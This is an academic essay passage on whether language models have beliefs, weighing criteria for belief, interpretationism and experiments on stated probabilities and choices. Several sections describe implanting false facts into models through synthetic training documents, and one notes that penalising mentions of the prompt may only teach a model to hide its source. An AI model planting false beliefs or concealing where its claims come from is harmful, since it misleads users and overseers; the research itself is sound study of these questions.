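In court, the lawyer's acceptance largely meets three of the four criteria for belief. It guides what she says, and it fits with her other claims, such as that somebody else must have had the car keys. It also stays the same whether she is discussing the phone records, the medical evidence or the character of a witness. Only accuracy counts against it, and only because the client is guilty.

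A language model's representation of some claims could meet all four criteria even if the model only accepted those claims and didn't believe them. Suppose an assistant treats as settled whatever the standard reference works say, because its job requires this. The representation that marks those claims would be accurate on any test a researcher could easily assemble. It would also be coherent, work across subjects and guide the assistant's answers. The requirement that a state match exactly one list doesn't exclude this case, because acceptance is neither a desire nor an intention. The four criteria seem to describe something that beliefs and acceptances have in common.

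### Changing the stakes and the evidence

Friedman and Duede note that philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by how they vary. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptances shift with the practical stakes.

A researcher would test the response to evidence by keeping the purpose fixed and adding new information. Suppose a model is drawing up a budget that assumes a bridge will open in June, and then reads an engineer's report that the foundations have cracked. If it had believed the bridge would open in June, it should now expect a delay and revise its other forecasts to match. If it had only accepted June for the budget, it might leave the budget unchanged but name a later month when asked for its best guess.

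The test of stakes is less straightforward, because stakes also affect what believers do. Suppose a skater has a credence of 0.95 that the ice will hold. She gains 10 points if it holds and loses 100 if she falls through. Her expected gain is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5 points, so she skates. If she would lose 1,000 points by falling through, the expected result is a loss of 40.5, so she stays on the bank, though her credence hasn't changed. A researcher therefore has to look at choices across many stakes and ask whether a single credence explains them all. A credence of 0.95 predicts that the skater will stop skating once the loss from falling through exceeds 190 points. Someone who had merely accepted that the ice was safe, say to plan a party, might ignore the possible loss until the purpose changed.

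Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran experiments that come close to these tests. They tried to implant false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Their methods included a persuasive system prompt and further training on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the claim as true. After either treatment, the model generally used the claims in practical tasks and in reasoning about their distant consequences. A standard truth probe gave similar results for both treatments, mostly classifying the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except with the most blatant falsehoods.

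The difference appeared when the researchers challenged the false claims. In one test, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns of debate. The model trained on documents mostly kept its false claims, while the prompted model often abandoned them. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the prompt hadn't changed the model's underlying beliefs. The prompted claims therefore look like acceptances that a probe had classified as true. But they could also have been weak beliefs, since one system prompt is much less evidence than 40,000 documents, and a sensible believer would give up a belief based on it sooner.

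In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train Qwen3-8B to believe any fact placed in a marked slot in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact in the slot. Before this training, when the model went along with such a fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source. After training on 10,000 facts, it acted on facts it had not trained on without citing the prompt 86% of the time on simple questions, up from 9%. Reinforcement learning that penalised any mention of the prompt raised the rate further, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that this stage might only have taught the model to stop mentioning its source.

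The researchers also examined the models' internal activations with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they would tend to produce. Words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared often when the original model processed answers that relied on a false fact. In the trained model, they appeared no more often than with true facts. Yet the trained model still gave way to a sceptical user more readily than models trained more thoroughly, on documents about a single fact. A checklist that doesn't require stability would miss this difference in how firmly the models held the claims.

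### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers should first study what models do, then use those findings to guide the study of their internals. They borrow the argument from neuroscience. Biologists had carefully mapped how weakly electric fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They learned only by watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrow, local ones. When they tested narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

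Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as a language model's natural environment. They suggest varying four parts of it: the model's weights and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools available, and how much of the earlier conversation the model can draw on. They also suggest recording the model's behaviour, including what it writes and which tools it uses.

They also want the tests to be severe, a term from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A false hypothesis would almost certainly fail a severe test. Suppose a model that believed a set of claims would pass a probe test 95% of the time, and a model that only accepted them would pass 90% of the time. Someone who began by thinking belief and mere acceptance equally likely should, after a pass, have a credence of 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 0.51, that the model believes the claims. They would have learned almost nothing from the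 test. If the pass rates on a test with changed stakes were 90% and 10%, their credence after a pass would be 0.90.

One of Friedman and Duede's examples is an experiment in which Geng and colleagues asked models for their opinions on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then observed whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models had debated the issue or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede say this result can be reported without assuming that the models have genuine beliefs. This is useful for deciding how far to trust a model after a long conversation, but it doesn't settle whether the models have beliefs.

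Behaviour may also fail to distinguish belief from acceptance. Soter points out that someone who fully succeeded in accepting a claim could reason and act exactly as a believer would. The believer would do so by default, whereas the accepter would have to keep noticing her contrary belief, blocking its effects and redirecting her thoughts. Soter expects this to take effort, so distraction should make an accepter slip. If something similar happens in a network, the blocked belief would most likely be found in the activations. Friedman and Duede don't rule out studying activations, and deny only that it can provide most of the account.

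### Properties that coincide with truth

Premise 3 assumes that researchers can tell whether a representation tracks truth or something that usually goes with it. Friedman and Duede's example of such a property, "being widely believed by experts", is especially hard to distinguish from truth. When researchers label a statement about chemistry as true, they rely on what chemists believe, so a probe trained on those labels learns to predict expert opinion as much as truth.

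Friedman and Duede cite experiments on the board game Othello in which probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled squares as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". A probe tests for the distinction that researchers thought to label, and the network may be using a different one.

The coherence criterion can help distinguish a model's credences from its representation of what experts believe if researchers apply it to open questions, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. Credences for "even" and "odd" would add up to 1, but a representation of what experts believe should give both a value near 0, because experts believe neither. However, a representation of what most experts would say if they had to guess could also pass this test.

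### Believers who would fail

If the four criteria are necessary for belief, anything that clearly has beliefs should meet them. The accuracy criterion is the easiest to challenge. A network trained on text that consistently reverses the facts might deny that Paris is in France and plan its journeys accordingly. It would seem to have beliefs, nearly all of them false. But the accuracy criterion covers only what a model should have learned to get right, so it might not apply to this network. For such models, Herrmann and Levinstein would consider testing for reasonableness instead. The philosopher David Lewis similarly held that an interpreter should attribute to people the mistakes the interpreter would have made with the same evidence and training.

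A probe might not detect the error. If the network swapped every statement with its negation, a probe trained on the correct labels could still score perfectly by reading the network's scale backwards. The researcher would discover the mistake only by intervening, when a push towards what the probe labelled "true" made the network reject the statement.

No one has built a model that is wrong about everything, but Slocum and colleagues created a small-scale version by implanting falsehoods in models. In a stricter test on a smaller model, they trained probes specifically to distinguish the implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all of those about events after the end of the model's original training data. So a linear probe can't always distinguish a model's representation of a false claim from its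 representation of genuine knowledge.

Coherence faces a different kind of counterexample. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. Asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he answers at once that she is the person in apartment 23-H. Asked who lives in 23-H, he can't answer. They also describe a witness who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, and just as confidently helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless one. Saying that she believes both things, or that she is confused, isn't enough, because either description would fit a second witness equally well if he helped draw a bearded face but picked clean-shaven men.

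Elga and Rayo's "access table" lists the information a person can use in each situation. Such a table can also describe one of the models that Slocum and colleagues trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Under that law, doubling the distance between two objects would cut the pull between them to an eighth, instead of the actual quarter.

| Situation | Information available |
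|---|---|
| Witness looks at a line-up | The culprit had a thin, bearded face |
| Witness helps with a sketch | The culprit had a fat, beardless face |
| Model solves a physics problem | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Model looks for errors in a text that states this law | The law is false |

Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021) turns the idea into a decision theory in which a mind has a separate set of credences for each kind of choice. Each set can be coherent, but credences from different sets need not fit together. Suppose the witness's credence in a beard is 0.9 at the line-up and 0.1 with the artist. Averaging them gives 0.5, which wrongly predicts that she will hesitate. Her 0.9 for a beard at the line-up and her 0.9 for no beard with the artist add up to 1.8, while coherent credences would add up to 1. She therefore fails a coherence test that pools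 the two situations, but she obviously has beliefs about the culprit.

Fragmentation also complicates the test for acceptance. If a model's answers change from one context to another, it may have accepted a claim for one purpose, or it may have beliefs that it can access only in certain situations. How the model responds to evidence should distinguish these cases better than whether its answers stay the same. Clear evidence against a fragmented belief should change it, at least if the evidence arrives in the situation where the belief is active. But a model can keep accepting a claim despite such evidence for as long as the purpose lasts.

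### Uniformity and the researcher's instruments

Herrmann and Levinstein concede that a model could track truth piecemeal, using one mechanism for cities and another for people's motives and being right about both, and still have beliefs in some sense. This effectively gives up uniformity as a necessary condition for belief.

Suppose that on Monday, researchers can't find any pattern in how the model stores its verdicts. On Friday, a laboratory publishes a theory that predicts which layer and direction to use for any new subject. The representation now counts as uniform, even though the model and its answers haven't changed. On the constitutive reading, the laboratory's paper would have helped to give the model beliefs, which can't be right. Herrmann and Levinstein insist that the requirement stays the same and that only what satisfies it depends on the available methods. The problem remains,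 because whether the model meets the requirement still changes between Monday and Friday.

The other two readings avoid this problem. On the evidential reading, researchers have found better evidence of beliefs the model already had. On the pragmatic reading, talk of the model's beliefs has become more useful. Both readings still need a limit on what counts as uniform. Otherwise any collection of mechanisms would qualify, because a researcher could always write a rule that used one direction for cities and another for chemistry. To count as uniform, a rule should predict which direction to use for a new subject before anyone has checked the answers in that subject.

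### How to weigh the criteria

Even if all four criteria matter, the standard gives no way to combine them. Suppose two candidate representations have the following invented scores:

| Candidate | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Which of them is more belief-like depends on the arithmetic:

| Method | A | B | More belief-like |
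|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.738 | 0.763 | B |
| Average with use counted double | 0.770 | 0.730 | A |
| Lowest single score | 0.500 | 0.600 | B |
| Equal weights, with accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 | 0.725 | 0.713 | A |

With the original scores, A takes the lead once use counts more than 4/3 as much as each other criterion. The last row is more troubling because it keeps the weights equal. On a test where guessing earns 0.5, a score of 0.80 is only 60% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, while an intervention that does nothing scores 0 for use. Rescaling the test score so that guessing also earns 0 is enough to reverse the result, so even equal weights aren't a neutral choice.

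On the pragmatic reading, this may be harmless, since a researcher has reason to prefer A for changing a model's answers by editing its activations and B for reading its opinions on an unfamiliar subject. On the evidential reading, researchers could in principle learn the weights from cases where they already knew what a model believed, but they have no undisputed cases. The constitutive reading requires a correct set of weights, which the usual theories of belief don't supply.

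### The graded and pragmatic defence

Herrmann and Levinstein can reply that their criteria come in degrees and that they aimed only to find representations that can "fruitfully play the role of belief" in language models.

On the constitutive reading, treating belief as a matter of degree helps with some of the counterexamples. The witness and the piecemeal model can have beliefs to a lesser extent, although it seems odd to say that the witness believes less than other people when she is equally confident in both situations. Treating belief this way doesn't help with acceptance, which can score highly on the criteria without being belief. It also doesn't explain how a laboratory's paper could give a model beliefs.

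The evidential reading, on which meeting the criteria is only evidence of belief, is much easier to defend. A network trained on reversed facts matters little here if almost nobody builds one. Acceptance is a more serious problem, because assistants routinely go along with claims for the sake of a task. If high scores are about as common with acceptance as with belief, they are poor evidence of belief.

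The difference between believing and accepting affects predictions about what a model will do, so a defender of the pragmatic reading can't dismiss it as a matter for philosophers. In practical tasks and on a standard probe, the prompted models looked much like the models trained on documents, but they behaved differently when someone challenged them. Anyone who had relied on the attribution of belief would have predicted that behavior wrongly.

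The most promising repair is to add a requirement about how the representation changes, which Herrmann and Levinstein's standard leaves open. The requirement could be that the representation shifts when the model meets relevant evidence and stays the same when only the purpose or the stakes change. It shouldn't be that the model gives the same answer in every context, since people with fragmented beliefs don't. Researchers could test both conditions with existing probes by measuring the representation of the same claim before and after each kind of change.

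## The interpretationist objection: belief depends on the best account of the whole system

A test of how a representation responds to evidence would still examine only one part of a network. Interpretationists think that what a system believes depends on which set of beliefs and desires makes the best sense of everything it does. On their view, no part of the system has to correspond to any one of those beliefs.

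### Three accounts of interpretation

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Donald Davidson imagines an interpreter trying to understand a foreign language without a dictionary or a bilingual helper. The interpreter can tell when a speaker holds a sentence true. For example, Kurt holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him. The sentence probably means that it is raining, but it could mean that the sun is shining if Kurt is always wrong about the weather. Speakers hold a sentence true because of both what it means and what they believe, so the interpreter has to work out meaning and belief from the same evidence. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to assume that speakers are mostly consistent and, by the interpreter's own standards, mostly right.

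In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis lists six constraints on the answer. Under the rationalization principle, Karl's beliefs and desires have to give him good reasons for what he does. Under Lewis's version of charity, the interpreter should attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have given his life history, including any mistakes that history would lead a sensible person to make. The other four constraints concern language. Karl should generally try to speak truthfully, his beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, and simple rules should generate the meanings of his sentences. His beliefs should also be the same whether the interpreter states them in Karl's language or in their own.

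DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* quotes Daniel Dennett's account of what he calls the intentional stance. You treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett contrasts this with predicting from the laws of physics and with predicting from a thing's design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour they set. If you can predict a system's behaviour well from the intentional stance, Dennett says, it is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini).

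The three disagree about how belief relates to language. Davidson works out belief and meaning together, and he held that a creature without language couldn't have beliefs. Dennett is willing to attribute beliefs to frogs and chess computers. Lewis would work out Karl's beliefs and desires from his behaviour before working out what his words mean. The philosopher Adam Pautz discusses a recent theory by J. Robert G. Williams that was inspired by Lewis. It can be illustrated by interpreting Sally, an ancestor of modern humans who lived before language.

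Neither Davidson's method nor Lewis's fits a language model easily. A chatbot mostly writes, so an interpreter who followed Lewis's order would have little other behaviour to work with before deciding what the words meant. Davidson's interpreter would have plenty of sentences, but couldn't match "It's raining" to rain near the chatbot and would have to match it to the text in the prompt instead. The two versions of charity also give different results for a model trained on falsified text, because only Lewis's easily allows the model to be wrong about nearly everything.

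### From a whole agent to one part

Herrmann and Levinstein base their accuracy criterion partly on Davidson and their coherence criterion partly on theories of rational belief. An interpretationist can object that these principles apply to an interpretation of a whole agent, whereas the checklist uses them to test one internal part.

The change gives accuracy a different role. Davidson's interpreter uses accuracy to choose an interpretation, assuming that Kurt is mostly right in order to find out what Kurt's sentences mean. If an interpretation makes Kurt wrong about half of everything, Davidson rejects the interpretation. A researcher with a probe already knows what the sentences mean and uses accuracy to grade the representation, so a representation that gets 55% fails.

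The checklist also separates belief from desire, whereas interpretationists attribute the two together. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* calls them a "package deal". A truth direction has no desires, so it can't have reasons to do anything. The use criterion comes closest to addressing this, but Herrmann and Levinstein concede that testing it fully would require a better understanding of the whole model.

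Dennett has a well-known example of a belief without a matching internal state. A programmer told him that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But the program contained nothing like "get the queen out early". The habit resulted from many other rules working together. If the program really had this belief, having a belief can't require an internal representation with the same content.

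The opposite case is also possible. Suppose a model's activations separate true from false statements in every subject, and the model uses this information to answer true-or-false questions, but it otherwise behaves incoherently. It recommends an umbrella and then advises leaving it at home, or plans a visit to a museum that it has just described as closed. The representation could do well on all four criteria, at least if researchers tested its use only with true-or-false questions, but an interpretationist might still conclude that the model has no beliefs.

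Herrmann and Levinstein can accept the chess example, because they never claimed that every belief is an internal representation. The objection is mainly a problem for the constitutive reading of their list. On the evidential reading, there is still good reason to examine a model's internal representations. If attributing beliefs to the model makes sense of its behaviour, something in the network produces that behaviour, and an accurate, coherent and widely used representation is a natural candidate.

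### Interpreting a language model

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, say that a good explanation of behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires should predict accurately, apply in many circumstances that can be specified independently, and be easy to use. Someone could explain a falling apple by its desire to reach the ground, but there is no independent way to tell when the apple has this desire, so the explanation predicts almost nothing. By contrast, a woman's desire for coffee predicts that she will buy a cup, that she won't want another after drinking several, and that she may well want one tomorrow.

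In one of their examples, a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like. The model might reply that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. Its weights and training data fully explain this answer, but nobody could use that explanation to predict its next answer. The model's answers are much easier to predict if we suppose that it believes Lu is a French history professor and has some general beliefs about such people. This works even if the model makes things up. If it claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, it will probably put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if it contradicted itself about everything, an interpretationist would conclude that it had no beliefs.

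Lederman and Mahowald don't require a particular internal state for each belief. They also don't expect better interpretability research to undermine the case for beliefs, because they think its explanations will be about as hard to use as neuroscientific explanations of human behaviour. That prediction could be wrong. They accept that another explanation can replace one based on beliefs, as it does for ELIZA, an early chatbot whose behaviour is better explained by a lookup table. A simple enough account of a network's workings would compete with belief-based explanations in the same way.

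Goldstein and Levinstein are less confident. They think text gives a model enough ways to act, and they find coding agents especially suggestive. These are language models with tools, which break a task into steps, run tests and change their plans when something fails. However, the agents' goals come from the user's instructions, and Goldstein and Levinstein describe the agents as starting each session with no memory of the last. Small changes in a prompt can also greatly change a model's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this sensitivity potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

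They suggest two replies. One is that each session creates a different agent, so a model that writes poetry on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday hasn't changed its mind. The other is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe to achieve it. The second reply needs an independent way to tell what will please the user. Otherwise it could explain any inconsistency after the fact, just as the apple's desire to fall could explain any fall.

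In *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025), Goldstein and Lederman use this view to work out which entity is the believer. As Beckmann and Butlin describe it in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the interpreter looks for entities whose behaviour fits a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. The model in the earlier example plays a medieval astronomer in one conversation and helps with physics homework in another. No coherent set of beliefs about the Sun would fit both conversations, but a separate set might fit each. Goldstein and Lederman therefore treat each conversation as roughly its own agent.

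All of these accounts limit charity. People shiver and misspeak, and nobody explains a shiver by what the person believes. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) compares strange behaviour in language models to puzzles social scientists face when studying unfamiliar cultures, and argues that some of it is best explained in non-rational terms. An interpreter therefore has to decide which outputs to treat as actions and which to treat like shivers. If the interpreter decided this only after an interpretation had failed, any output that didn't fit could be dismissed as a shiver, and the interpretation could never be wrong.

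### Thermometers

A thermometer on the wall reads 20°C. We can easily predict its behaviour by supposing that it believes the room is at 20°C and wants to display the truth. Few people think it believes anything, so interpretationists need to say what is missing.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use William Child's distinction between two forms of interpretationism. According to pure interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs if it can be interpreted as having them. Some versions may therefore count a thermometer as a believer. According to supplemented interpretationism, being interpretable in this way is sufficient only when further conditions hold. Dennett's condition, as they describe it, is that attributing beliefs to the system should explain its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does.

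The thermometer fails this test. If it contains mercury, knowing that mercury expands when it warms up is enough to predict every ordinary reading. Knowing the properties of mercury also lets us predict that the thermometer will stop working at about −39°C, when mercury freezes. Attributing a belief about the weather to the thermometer wouldn't lead anyone to expect that. Language models do better, because there is no account of their workings that anyone could use to predict their answers about Lu.

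But Dennett's condition seems to make belief depend on which other explanations are available. Suppose someone discovered a simple theory that predicted everything a model wrote without mentioning beliefs. On a naive version of the view, the model would lose its beliefs when the theory was discovered, much as a laboratory's paper seemed to give a model beliefs under the uniformity criterion. Interpretationists can avoid this by saying that belief depends on the best explanation, whether or not anyone has found it. Lederman and Mahowald similarly say that ancient people who thought apples wanted to fall were mistaken about how good their explanation was. But interpretationists then can't be sure that today's models have beliefs, since there may be a better explanation that nobody has thought of.

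DeVita thinks interpretationism still attributes too much. An autonomous vacuum cleaner behaves as if it wants to clean the floor, but he says this explanation isn't "tracking reality", and that the same words applied to chatbots suggest a human psychology they may lack. The philosopher David Chalmers would attribute only "quasi-beliefs" to such systems. These help to explain behaviour without implying that the system has beliefs in the full sense. DeVita finds such explanations hollow. Goldstein takes a stronger view, comparing beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist if they are part of the best theory of geology. On this view, a system has beliefs in the full sense if they are part of the best theory of its behaviour.

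### Predicting choices from one number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, based an experiment on the interpretationist idea. If a model acts on a belief about a question, a single number, its degree of belief, should predict its answers to many different prompts about that question. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in three domains with 500 cases each.

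In the medical domain, each case was a patient from an American health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second domain used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, the model read about a social science experiment and judged which of two groups would have the higher average result.

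Each case came with 16 questions. Three asked how likely something was: one for a probability, one for a range of probabilities and one for a verbal rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One decision had no further conditions. The other 12 combined four levels of risk with three ways of describing them:

| Screen if the probability is at least | Bet that the patient has the disease | Cost of missing a case |
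|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | Win 2 points or lose 1 | 2 times a needless screening |
| 20% | Win 4 points or lose 1 | 4 times a needless screening |
| 10% | Win 9 points or lose 1 | 9 times a needless screening |
| 5% | Win 19 points or lose 1 | 19 times a needless screening |

A risk-neutral person should make the same decision under each description in a row. Someone with credence *p* who can win *r* points or lose 1 expects *pr* − (1 − *p*) points, which is positive when *p* is above 1/(*r* + 1), or 20% when *r* = 4.

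Smolin and Wilder represent the model's degree of belief in each case by a hidden variable *z* between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no decision *j*,

logit Pr(yes) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* logit(*z*), where logit(*z*) = ln[*z* / (1 − *z*)]

Each question has its own constants α*ⱼ* and β*ⱼ*, which stay the same from case to case. Because β*ⱼ* has to be positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(*z*) = −α*ⱼ*/β*ⱼ*, and a larger β*ⱼ* makes the change from "no" to "yes" sharper. With α = 2.2 and β = 2, for example, the two answers are equally likely at a belief of about 0.25. The chance of "yes" is about 10% at a belief of 0.1 and 80% at a belief of 0.4.

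The probabilities that the model states follow a beta distribution, which spreads values between 0 and 1:

stated probability ~ Beta(*z*φ, (1 − *z*)φ)

Its average is *z*, and a larger φ means less scatter. The stated probability is therefore a noisy measurement of the belief, as is every other answer.

The researchers estimated the constants from one set of cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three probability questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden variable or allowing more complicated curves made no detectable difference.

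This test is more lenient than it looks. Because each decision has its own constants, a model could treat a 5% threshold and a 33.3% threshold identically and still fit. Smolin and Wilder therefore ran a stricter test that used the threshold τ*ⱼ* implied by the instructions:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β[logit(*z*) − logit(τ*ⱼ*)]

Here all the questions share α and β. The researchers estimated them from two of the three descriptions, or two of the three domains, and predicted decisions in the third. They also predicted decisions when both the description and the domain were new. The AUROC stayed close to 1 for the most capable models, but predictions for weaker models became significantly worse.

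Weaker models also showed framing effects. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently. These effects were largely absent in the strongest models. For the best of them, the stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

### Shared beliefs or shared information

All 16 questions about a patient include the same description of the patient, which could explain the fit without any belief. For comparison, a weather station might show the temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit and have a light that comes on at 20°C. Either reading is enough to predict the other and whether the light is on, because all three depend on the same air temperature. A single hidden variable would therefore fit the station's outputs almost perfectly.

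The fit rules out some possibilities. If a model had based its stated probabilities mainly on a patient's age and its bets mainly on blood pressure, a single variable would have predicted its decisions poorly. The strongest models evidently combine a patient's information in much the same way for every question. But this doesn't require a common internal state, because 16 separate calculations could all weigh the information similarly.

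In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases from each domain and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five separate times without committing to a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning, which gave 750 answers per model and domain. All 25 answers about a case were based on the same description, so the description couldn't explain differences among them. About half of the variation within a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had started with.

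In a second version, they sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked the model all 16 questions after each. Answers generally predicted each other better, sometimes much better, when they followed the same piece of reasoning. Answers that followed different reasoning still had some predictive value. This partly supports Goldstein and Lederman's practice of assigning beliefs to individual conversations, though it also suggests that conversations with the same model have a good deal in common.

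A sceptic can reply that the reasoning is just more shared text. If it includes a statement that the patient's age is a worrying sign, every later answer can draw on that statement. Smolin and Wilder accept that someone could agree with all their results and still deny that those results are evidence of belief.

Interpretationists don't need to exclude this possibility, since people's answers also agree partly because they draw on the same evidence. They do need a reason to treat a language model differently from a weather station. The strongest evidence comes from predictions in new domains. If a model only assessed kidney patients, we could just call it a risk calculator. That description makes it harder to explain why the same constants work for patients, suspected werewolves and psychology experiments. The idea that the model acts on its degree of belief accounts for all three, and Lederman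 and Mahowald ask for this kind of predictive power. The range of behaviour is still narrow, since every test was a single decision about a yes-or-no question.

### When statements and choices disagree

Other researchers have found less agreement. Smolin and Wilder cite Pal and colleagues' *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) for the finding that models' stated beliefs are inconsistent with their actions. They also cite Chen and colleagues' *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (2026) for evidence that models' stated probabilities violate the rules of probability.

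Yamin and colleagues, in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), derive a test from decision theory. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 20% chance of kidney disease but recommends screening only 50 of them. If those 50 turn out to have the disease more often than the rest, the model's recommendations used information that its stated probabilities left out. A number that captured everything the model took into account would leave no such difference. In formal terms, the outcome *Y* and the decision *D* should be independent given the belief *Z*:

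*Y* ⊥ *D* | *Z*

Smolin and Wilder applied this test to the beliefs they had inferred from all 16 answers. For highly capable models, the average violation was small, below 5% on their scale.

These results are compatible if the mismatches come mostly from weaker models, or from treating one stated probability as the belief itself. Smolin and Wilder treat a stated probability as one noisy measurement of the belief, which allows for some disagreement between what a model says and what it does. They conclude that even weaker models can have degrees of belief that affect all their decisions, though not necessarily on the scale of the probabilities they state. This is plausible, but it makes the claim that a model has beliefs harder to refute.

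Mismatches are weaker evidence against belief in language models if people show them too. In the comic dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), an audience member objects to the word "beliefs", and the speaker replies that people's reported beliefs also depend on how researchers ask for them and don't necessarily explain people's decisions. If occasional mismatches ruled out belief, most people would have very few beliefs. The comparison is limited, though, because we have independent reason to think that people have beliefs, while whether language models have them is the question at issue.

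### Two readings of a refused bet

Even perfectly consistent choices may not reveal a belief. Suppose a model refuses a bet that would win it one point if it rains tomorrow and cost it one point if it doesn't. Let *p* be its credence in rain, and let λ be how heavily it weighs a loss compared with a gain of the same size. The bet is then worth

*p* − λ(1 − *p*)

If the model treats gains and losses alike, a credence of 0.45 in rain explains the refusal, since 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10. If it weighs losses double, it would also refuse with a credence of 0.60, since 0.60 − 2 × 0.40 = −0.20. The refusal therefore fits both a model that thinks it will probably stay dry and one that thinks it will probably rain.

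An interpretationist can ask for more behavioural evidence. If the prize rises to 1.3 points, the first reading predicts that the model will accept the bet and the second predicts that it will refuse. But someone who favours the second reading could change the credence from 0.60 to about 0.62. Both readings would then predict that the model accepts any bet on rain with a prize above about 1.22 points. They would still differ on an even-money bet against rain. On the first reading, the model would accept it, because it expects to gain 0.55 − 0.45, or 0.10 points. On the second, it would refuse, because it weighs losses double and thinks it would probably lose.

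A harder case is a farmer who has a credence of 0.60 that it will rain and values money more in dry weather, because a drought would ruin her crops. If a dollar is worth 11/6 as much to her when it stays dry, she will accept and refuse exactly the same small bets on rain as someone with a credence of 0.45 who values money equally in either weather, so no series of such bets could distinguish them. For the farmer, the ratio of the expected value of a dollar received if it stays dry to that of a dollar received if it rains is (0.40 × 11/6) / 0.60, or about 1.22. For the other person it is 0.55/0.45, which is the same.

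Smolin and Wilder's method has a similar problem. If they doubled the odds of every inferred belief, turning 0.45 into about 0.62, they could adjust αⱼ for each decision and predict the model's choices exactly as well. They fix the scale by assuming that the probabilities a model states match its beliefs on average. That assumption is reasonable for an honest model, but it would fail for one that systematically understated its confidence.

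A representationalist would look for the missing evidence inside the system. Suppose the farmer's brain, or a network that behaved like her, had one state that changed with the weather forecast and another that changed with the value of money. Editing the first should affect both the bets and the decision to carry an umbrella, while editing the second should affect only the bets. If researchers could also show that the first state stood for 0.60, they would have settled the matter. Goldstein and Levinstein think that such access makes questions about belief easier for representationalists than for interpretationists.

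Measuring the model's confidence is harder than finding the state. Adding ln 2 to the constant *b* in a linear probe doubles the odds it reports for every statement, so 0.45 again becomes about 0.62. Researchers usually choose *b* so that the probe's output matches how often statements are true, which calibrates the probe but doesn't show how confident the model is. To learn that, they would have to look at how the rest of the network uses the state, and so return to studying what the model does. Friedman and Duede make a related point about desires, that even perfect access to a network's internals might be neither necessary nor sufficient for discovering what it wants.

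The interpretationist can also use evidence other than bets. The farmer would probably carry an umbrella and tell a friend to expect rain. Lewis's version of charity also helps, because it lets an interpreter attribute unusual desires only if the agent's history would explain them. The farmer has crops to worry about, but an ordinary chatbot has no obvious reason to value points more on dry days.

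If two interpretations still fitted equally well, Davidson would say that there was nothing further to discover. He compares such cases to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where different numbers describe the same facts. The comparison is less convincing here because the two interpretations differ on whether the farmer thinks rain is more likely than not, while switching temperature scales never changes which of two days is warmer.

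Lewis was more optimistic. If the known constraints allowed two perfect solutions that differed about what Karl believed, he would conclude that a constraint was missing. Lewis also counted every physical fact about Karl as evidence, including the state of his brain. An interpretationist who follows Lewis can therefore study a model's activations too, without expecting to find a separate state for each belief.

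## The dispositionalist objection: belief is a pattern of behaviour across contexts

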